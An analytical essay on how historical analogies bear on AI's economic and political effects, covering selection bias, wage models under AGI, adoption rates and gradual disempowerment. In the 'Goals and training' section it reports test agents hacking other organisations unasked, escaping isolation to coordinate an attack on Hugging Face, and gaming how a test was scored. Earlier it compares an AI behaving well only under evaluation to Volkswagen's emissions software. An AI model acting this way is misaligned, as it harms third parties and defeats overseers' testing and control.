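*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) distinguishes a technology's structural consequences, which follow from how it works, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. Printing presses necessarily made identical copies possible, but they split the Catholic Church only with the help of translators and sympathetic princes. By the same reasoning, spinning machines were almost bound to make hand-spun yarn uncompetitive, but they did not determine who could vote on the tariff.

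### Miller's catalogue

James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (January 2026) pairs thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence could go wrong with dozens of cases from history, business and biology. It compares Volkswagen's engine software, which cut emissions only when it detected an official test, to an AI that behaves well only under evaluation. It also compares banks that governments dare not let fail to AI systems that people depend on too much to switch off.

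A single precedent is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. The Volkswagen case shows that a product can pass its tests and still behave differently on the road. It also suggests a mechanism that researchers can look for, in which the system detects signs that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

Other entries are less specific. Miller cites Bismarck, who outmanoeuvred his rivals to unify Germany, as an example of a strategist with longer plans and better information. It is hard to know from this what to test for in an AI. Cancer, factory farming and nuclear launch plans each appear under two risks, so the entries are not all independent.

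One of Miller's examples, in which Soviet factories met a quota set in tons by making a few huge, useless nails, probably never happened. Readers traced the story to a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. One of them pointed to a real case that would have been a better example, in which officials in the Ryazan region slaughtered dairy cows as well as beef cattle to try to keep an impossible promise about meat. The nail story survived because it was memorable, and any list of striking examples risks including false ones for the same reason.

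The larger problem is that the catalogue leaves out cases in which societies or bodies successfully defended themselves. One reader asked for such cases, since most people's immune systems cope with most threats and most governments are not run by their own guards.

Miller's section on hired soldiers lists ten examples of hired power turning on an employer or becoming too strong for it, including IBM's loss of control to Microsoft. But the Swiss Guard has protected popes since 1506 and Britain has recruited Gurkhas from Nepal since 1815, and neither force has seized power. Some of Miller's examples also ended badly for the rebels. Carthage defeated its mercenaries, an Ottoman sultan destroyed the elite Janissary infantry that had served his predecessors, and the Wagner Group's march on Moscow in 2023 lasted about a day.

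### Counting only the disasters

Such a list can't give a probability. Suppose there have been 200 contacts between a stronger and a weaker society, and in 10 of them the weaker society lost its land and government. The other 190 ended in trade, tribute or the strangers sailing home, and hardly anyone remembers them. A writer who collects famous contacts would find 10 disasters out of 10, although the true rate would be 5%.

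Suppose there were only 12 contacts, with the same 10 disasters. The true rate would be 83%, but the writer's list would be the same. Adding more detail about each disaster would not help tell the two histories apart.

The list can also mislead about causes. Suppose the weaker society was politically divided in 9 of the 10 disasters. Division looks like the reason, but that depends on the 190 forgotten contacts. Here are two versions of them:

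| | Disasters | Other outcomes | Share ending in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, divided societies | 9 | 171 | 5% |
| Version 1, united societies | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Version 2, divided societies | 9 | 19 | 32% |
| Version 2, united societies | 1 | 171 | 0.6% |

Anyone who studies only the disasters sees nine divided societies and one united society in both versions, even though division makes no difference in the first and makes disaster more than fifty times as likely in the second.

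This is selection on the outcome, and it has misled professional researchers too. In *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, Geddes (1990) tested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to their outcomes, and reached different conclusions from the original study every time. One of the arguments was that poor countries grew quickly by holding down organised labour. Plenty of slow-growing countries had also repressed labour, but the argument seemed convincing to people who looked mainly at fast-growing ones.

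*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, argues that researchers should worry about this bias even when they don't want to generalise. To decide whether smallpox, steel or allies mattered most in Mexico, a historian who only wants to understand Cortés still needs some idea of what happened to expeditions that lacked one of them.

The idea that Europe's "military revolution" explains its conquests may be an example of this mistake. *Myths of military revolution* points out that the features that defined the revolution in Europe were missing from the expeditions overseas. The idea seemed plausible because Europeans had changed how they fought at home and had also won overseas.

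Miller's catalogue of disasters is most useful for identifying mechanisms of harm, which can be worth guarding against even if they rarely operate. Air accident investigators study crashes rather than safe landings for the same reason, and flying has become much safer as a result. But investigators also know roughly how many flights land safely, so they can judge how rare crashes are. Nobody has a comparable count of contacts between unequal societies, so we can't use the catalogue to estimate how often such contacts end in disaster.

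### The optimists' list

The same criticism applies to the list of trades whose workers found new jobs. Its main fault is that every technology on it left most human abilities unmatched. A spinning mule could not look after a child or keep accounts, and a telephone exchange could not type a letter. The list may also omit bad outcomes, as historians long did with the hand spinners, but better research can correct that.

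Suppose every displaced worker could do five other jobs, and a technology can do each of them with independent probability *p*. The chance that it can do all five is then *p*^5.

| Share of jobs the technology can do | Displaced workers with no alternative |
|---|---|
| 2% | Almost none |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% |

A researcher who had studied only technologies in the first row, or only those in the first two, would correctly find that nearly all displaced workers had somewhere to go. But that finding would be a poor guide to the third row, even if it drew on many more examples from the first.

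The sum leaves out new tasks, which would give workers more alternatives. It also treats jobs as independent, but a machine that can do one office job can probably do similar ones, which would leave workers fewer alternatives. Past cases offer evidence that new tasks appear, but very little on whether people would still do them if a machine were nearly as versatile as they are. The closest case is the displacement of horses, but it is a single case, and horses differ from people in obvious ways.

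The pessimists have mostly chosen cases by how they ended, and the optimists have drawn theirs from a narrow range of causes. Combining the two lists would not cancel out these errors.

### How analogies shape policy

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use analogies to make decisions as well as to sell them. If so, weak analogies can do more harm than they would if leaders used them only to persuade. Khong studied the American decision to go to war in Vietnam in 1965, using interviews with senior officials and declassified documents.

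Three earlier events dominated the discussion. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, which seemed to show that concessions encourage aggressors. In Korea, American troops saved the South but also drew China into the war. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces beat the French. Khong argues that these comparisons can explain the government's choices. Korea, for example, was a reason to send troops but also a reason not to attack North Vietnam so hard that China would join in.

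Officials may still have preferred whichever analogy suited views they already held. George Ball, who opposed the war from inside the government, relied on the French defeat, and his colleagues replied that America was not France. They were right, but the difference did not prevent an American defeat. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that reasoning by analogy has the same weaknesses whether someone is choosing a restaurant for a date or deciding to invade Iraq.

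In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI and argues that they affect everything from what engineers build to how judges rule. Two of them are "labor enhancer" and "labor substitute". The first draws attention to how AI could add to workers' existing skills, and the second to retraining and compensation, so a minister who adopts either one is already leaning towards a policy.

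Courts face the same choice. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called these systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Critics of that description compare the systems to an art inspector who measures every picture, and this comparison would make a finding of copyright infringement less likely. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes AI regulation as switching between treating AI as a product, as infrastructure and as an intermediary like a social media platform.

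The effect of a metaphor has limits, though. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 2011 experiment in which some people read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who read "virus" emphasised measures resembling public health more, but most people in both groups still favoured law enforcement.

An analogy can also be useful when the two cases are not very similar. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It found that they often used the comparison to borrow concepts, learn from failures or make it possible to discuss bold proposals, none of which requires a close match. Differences between the cases can also be instructive. For example, inspectors can monitor uranium much more easily than software, so several researchers suggest monitoring the chips that run AI instead.

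The displacement cases can help governments prepare without knowing how many workers AI will displace. For example, many American factory workers dropped out of the unemployment figures. A government can start tracking people who drop out this way, whether AI eventually displaces 1% of workers or half of them.

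## How general-purpose AI differs from the earlier cases

General-purpose AI differs from looms, tractors and conquerors in five ways that seem to affect the mechanisms behind the earlier outcomes. Whether it displaces 1% of workers or half of them depends partly on these differences. AI can do many kinds of work, companies can copy it, and it is improving quickly, so the reassuring cases are weaker grounds for optimism about AI. But people also train AI, own it and write the laws that govern it, which makes the frightening cases less worrying as precedents, at least for now.

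### A machine for the new jobs too

Each earlier machine left most work to people. A calculator did arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide what to calculate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain that AI may be different because it can increasingly do both.

If general-purpose AI could also take over the new tasks that displaced workers might move into, horses would be a better precedent than telephone operators.

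AI is not that versatile yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported that it had given six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

### Restrepo's wage ceiling

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every job. (Han drew on Restrepo's work with Acemoglu, and Restrepo has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025.) He defines AGI as the point when methods exist for doing every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. He assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing and that competition makes employers pay people what their work adds to output.

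Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to grow with the economy, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at its present level without limiting the rest of the economy.

Comparative advantage does not reserve bottleneck work for people. Suppose AI cooks meals and only people deliver them. As computing power grows, AI can cook a hundred times as many meals, but the number of people available to deliver them stays the same. Delivery becomes so expensive that it becomes worthwhile to use some of the computing power for that instead. Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work.

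At that point the cost of computing limits wages. Suppose a processor can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work in one hour, and rents for $2 an hour. No employer would pay her more than $2 an hour, because a processor would do the same work for $2. But she can still earn $2, because hiring her frees a processor for some other use worth $2. If an hour of her work took 20 processor-hours, the limit would be $40 an hour.

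*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a September 2026 estimate of about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. The table shows how such falls would affect the most an employer would pay for an hour of a person's work.

| Processor-hours needed | At $2 per processor-hour | After a fivefold fall in cost | After a tenfold fall |
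|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| 20 | $40 | $8 | $4 |
| 500 | $1,000 | $200 | $100 |

A worker in the middle row who earns $30 an hour costs $10 less than the machine today, but would cost $22 more if the machine's cost fell fivefold. These rates of decline come from tests in subjects such as mathematics and software, so the cost of doing ordinary work may fall more slowly. In Restrepo's model, the fall also stops once the computing needed for each task reaches its minimum.

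### Would workers be poorer?

Restrepo nevertheless finds that people's total wages, adjusted for prices, would end up no lower than before AGI. Suppose 100 people can produce $3,000 worth of goods an hour without AI, or $30 each. If employers paid them $2 an hour and prices hadn't changed, they could move to a zone without AI, trade with one another and earn $30 again. A $2 wage can therefore last only if goods have become so cheap that $2 buys at least as much as $30 did. If they haven't, people, and the processors that could do their work, must cost more than $2 an hour.

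This guarantee applies to the total, not to each person. If replacing a plumber takes far more computing than replacing a bookkeeper, the plumber could gain while the bookkeeper loses.

It also doesn't protect labour's share of income. Suppose *Q* is the number of processors in the economy and *H* is the number needed to replace everyone's work. Once AI does some of every kind of work, labour's share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). That share is 50% when *Q* equals *H*, 5% when *Q* is 19 times *H*, and approaches zero as *Q* keeps growing.

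That could take a while. By the estimates Restrepo cites, all the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second, while a single brain performs 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would perform at least 80,000 times as many as the computers. But AI may need much less processing than a brain to do the same job.

The guarantee also requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce things, as Restrepo acknowledges. Horses could have kept working in a zone without tractors too, but each one needed about three acres, and farmers could earn more by using that land for something else. People also need land, energy and materials. Suppose people in the zone without AI earn $30 an hour and each uses land that rents for $5 per hour of work. A tenant keeps $25, but if AI companies bid the rent up to $20, she keeps only $10. Someone who owns her land still keeps $30 because she pays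 no rent.

Restrepo points out that the total income from wages, land and other scarce things would still be no lower, and he expects AGI to help produce more energy and usable land. That would be a good reason to own land, but it does not help people who rent.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, that the benefits to workers are "much less assured". Restrepo compares an economy with AGI to one with no automation, but today's economy already has a lot. Thompson and his coauthors cite research by Autor and Thompson showing that wages have fallen when machines took over mainly workers' most expert tasks. They also warn that owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, and that people might then not receive what their work adds to output.

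### What might stay with people

Restrepo also suggests that much of today's work may never be important enough to automate, which was the focus of Fortune's (2026) report on the paper. Companies might instead use their computing power for fusion energy or defence against asteroids. This would save jobs but not make wages grow. People doing supplementary work would have to earn less than it costs to replace them, or employers would replace them. His examples include customer support, which is an odd choice because entry-level employment there is already falling.

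Some jobs may require a person. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people watch partly because other people are struggling to win. Restrepo thinks enough AI can make up for the missing human touch in most work. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless team of superhuman experts who knew them perfectly. Some people probably would, but it is hard to guess how many.

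Machines may take longer to replace people in physical work than in office work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking or handling objects, which people find easy, takes machines far more computing than mathematics, which people find hard. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this observation to Restrepo's model. In the resulting model, if physical and cognitive work contribute equally to output, and machines can never do some essential part of the physical work, workers permanently keep half of all income.

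If physical work can be automated, even if doing so takes a huge amount of computing, labour's share still falls to zero in the end as long as computing keeps growing. In Bara's example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing as cognitive work and computing grows by about 22% a year, so physical work would be automated about 80 years after cognitive work. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, which is far from certain, computing would grow ten-million-fold in about 18 years.

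In the meantime, displaced office workers would look for physical jobs, as displaced weavers looked for farm work. Their arrival could lower pay in those jobs, even if labour's total income grew.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the scarce human work to be checking what AI produces and taking responsibility for it. New tasks of this kind helped earlier workers, but Catalini, Hui and Wu doubt that this one is secure, partly because AI is taking over the routine work that trains beginners. Experts who write down how they make their judgements also give companies the data to train AI to replace them.

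### Copying

The simplest examples of comparative advantage assume a fixed number of workers. The farmer with one horse and one tractor kept the horse because it freed the tractor for hauling. Suppose anyone can rent another tractor for $2 a day. People will keep renting them until hauling pays 4 cents a ton-mile, when the 50 ton-miles a tractor can haul in a day just cover its rent. The horse still has a comparative advantage in ploughing, but the 10 ton-miles of hauling it makes possible are now worth 40 cents, half its upkeep.

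Companies can copy AI workers, so they can add them much faster than anyone could build the tractors that replaced horses. This strengthens the comparison with horses. The hand weavers' decline also looks slow by comparison, because the number of power looms in Britain grew by only about 20% a year between 1813 and 1833, a small fraction of the present growth rate of AI computing.

In *What About the Horses*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the supply of workers has grown enormously before, and wages rose anyway because technology and investment grew faster. He expects AI to increase both. But the world's population has never grown by much more than 2% a year. Those additional people also spent their wages, often on things other people made, whereas the income from an AI worker goes to its owner.

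Readers of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok's earlier post, thought the disagreement was about whether AI will become so cheap and plentiful that hiring a person never pays. Tabarrok is more worried about robots that are as capable as people but fairly expensive. They could replace many workers without producing the large gains in income that might create other jobs, much like the machines in Acemoglu and Johnson's account of the weavers.

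Hardware limits how many copies of an AI can run, since each copy needs chips. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried to estimate the number OpenAI could run by comparing the text its models could process in a day with the amount a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. The article on Epoch AI's website explains a figure of 7 million workers, but its summary refers to "tens of millions", so these counts are rough. They also apply only to the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do.

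Hardware is becoming less of a limit. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient open models. An AI agent can work 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so the frontier copies could work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million employees. The number of hours doesn't establish how much the work is worth, as Epoch AI's test of real work shows.

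Econlib argues that computing will stay scarce enough to leave people work in which they have a comparative advantage. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but transistors are approaching the size of an atom, and chips will always need energy and land. Demand also grows as computing gets cheaper.

Better software can get around some of the limits on chips. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that, between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in computing, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Growing demand is a stronger argument for Econlib's view, because in Restrepo's model the price of renting a processor sets the limit on wages. If companies' demand for computing grows faster than factories can supply it, people's work stays valuable too.

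### Fast progress, slow firms

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

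In METR's January data, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. In May the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. Steam engine efficiency doubled about every 28 years between 1750 and 1900, by DeLong's figures, although efficiency and task length are very different measures.

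METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Its tasks are also mostly technical, with clear instructions and a clear test of success, while many jobs have neither. And completing a task half the time is not enough for most employers. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the failures, the chance of finishing it is about 0.1%.

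Firms are adopting AI much more slowly than it is improving. In July 2026 about 22% of US firms were using it, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, it would take almost five more years for half of firms to be using it.

Counting the firms that use AI can be misleading, however. In 1940 only 23% of American farms had a tractor, yet tractors provided 65% of the power, because farms with tractors used far more power than the others. If large companies adopt AI first, a small share of firms could account for a large share of jobs. The count could also exaggerate AI's effect, since a firm where one employee uses a chatbot may count the same as one that has automated a whole department.

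Cost is one reason for slow adoption. A 2024 study cited by Thompson and colleagues estimated that human workers would remain cheaper for decades in many jobs that computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The costs measured in recent AI tests have fallen much faster than that, but fitting a system into a particular workplace also costs money.

Later results have weakened Thompson and colleagues' other example. In October 2025 they cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker must work out unfamiliar rules. The best AI scored 16%, while people averaged 62%. They thought that closing gaps like this might take vastly more computing and greatly delay AGI. When a later set, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026, the best AI scored less than 1%. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the conditions the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare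 models, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Another explanation for slow adoption, from Catalini and colleagues, is the time people need to check AI's work. AI spread first in tasks such as chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can check the result in seconds. Checking a month of an AI agent's work takes much longer, and the cost of a person's time does not fall when chips get cheaper.

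In Restrepo's model, the effect on workers depends on which of these limits lasts. If AI can do a task but computing is scarce, employers automate gradually, and total wages rise meanwhile. Workers have time to move to tasks that still take too much computing to automate, much as English boot factories grew slowly enough for many craftsmen to keep working until they retired. If computing is plentiful but AI can't yet do the task, employers automate as soon as it can. A worker's pay may then fall suddenly, especially if that task was the last one she could do better than a machine. This is closer to what happened to telephone operators when their exchange switched to automatic dialing.

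The 2026 figures suggest that AI is improving fast while firms are changing slowly. The bootmakers remain a reasonable comparison as long as firms change slowly, but people starting their careers could feel the effects much earlier. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers may stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. A student might decide not to train as a translator, or an employer might cancel a training programme, before AI can do the work.

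### Goals and training

Unlike looms, AI agents can plan and pursue goals, but people choose what to train them to do, test them and can switch them off. This weakens the comparison with the conquests, because Moctezuma had no such control over Cortés, who had his own aims long before he reached Mexico. It also weakens the comparison with gorillas, which never had any influence over how people turned out.

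Training does not always produce what the trainers wanted. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems, although nobody had asked them to. Epoch AI also reported that agents had attempted exploits on its website during an outside safety evaluation.

The largest known incident was in July, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked out how to exchange messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

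These incidents show that agents can treat other people's property as a means to a goal their developers gave them, but they are not evidence that the agents wanted land or power, as the conquerors did. They also support the concern from the debate about human culture that testing one system at a time may miss what a large group of systems can do together.

Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of problem to become more common as AI takes on longer tasks. An agent can meet every target its employer measures without doing what the employer wanted. They also warn against relying on AI to check AI, because systems trained in similar ways may miss the same mistakes. If an employer gains from using unchecked agents while the harm falls on others, competition will encourage more such use.

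For now, people can intervene. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* The Aztecs had no such way to stop Cortés once he was in their capital. But a company can pause only if it notices the problem and is willing to accept the setback while its competitors carry on.

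### Gradual disempowerment

People also own AI and govern the places where it runs. Horses owned nothing, and Indian spinners had no vote in the Parliament that set their tariffs. In these respects, people today are most like the Japanese after 1853, who had their own government and could buy the new machines.

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that people lose this control step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue for it as follows:

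1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today.
2. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems cannot function without people's work.
3. If AI does the work, governments and companies have less need to keep people satisfied, and people have fewer ways to make them.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.

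In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. People can spend this much mainly because employers pay them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, rather than from its citizens' work, would have less reason to represent them. It might also need fewer human officials, who can refuse to carry out an order.

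If AI could do every kind of work, people would lose much of the leverage that a general strike gives them. Today a general strike would quickly stop most of the economy, because machines still depend on people. Once AI could do all the work, a strike would reduce output only by labour's share. If processors did work worth 19 times as much as people's work, output would fall by 5%. The title of Restrepo's paper refers to the same idea, that people would not be missed if they stopped working after AGI.

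Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people keep getting richer while they lose influence. Suppose people receive $50 trillion of the world's $100 trillion in yearly income, and later $100 trillion of $2,000 trillion. If prices stay the same, they can buy twice as much, but their share of the world's spending has fallen from 50% to 5%. In the absolute version, they can no longer afford necessities, because AI systems or their owners outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could lead to extinction and that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" to prevent it.

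The argument that people without jobs must become powerless is strongest where it describes a loss of bargaining power, but it overstates the link between being useful and having influence. Spain needed Indigenous labour in Mexico and treated the workers terribly. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democratic governments treat them well because they vote. This is a serious objection to the argument. But pensioners have children and neighbours who work, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day, so it is harder to know how secure pensioners would be if nobody's work were needed.

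Countries that rely on oil revenue are perhaps a closer comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing people's work. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, which suggests democratic institutions can survive this kind of income. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and most of its adults still have jobs.

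Kulveit and colleagues also assume that competition will punish companies that keep people in charge. This is plausible for decisions that must be made quickly, such as share trades, but less clear in medicine or engineering, where customers and insurers may pay for someone to check the work and accept liability. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to vouch for results to become one of a company's main advantages, though they fear that unchecked AI will be more profitable in the short run.

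Another objection is that people could live on what they own, but many people own little. One reader of *What About the Horses* also pointed out that some AI systems may eventually own themselves, which would require changing the law or getting around it. It would also raise a question from the debate over property rights, which is whether AI systems would keep respecting people's property once they held most of the wealth.

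The objections make gradual disempowerment look avoidable, though not unlikely. Restrepo suggests taxing the income from computing to pay everyone a basic income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Either policy would be easier to introduce while employers and governments still need people's work, but it would also have to last after that need had gone. Treaties that Native nations had signed from a position of strength gave them little protection once the settlers no longer needed their cooperation.
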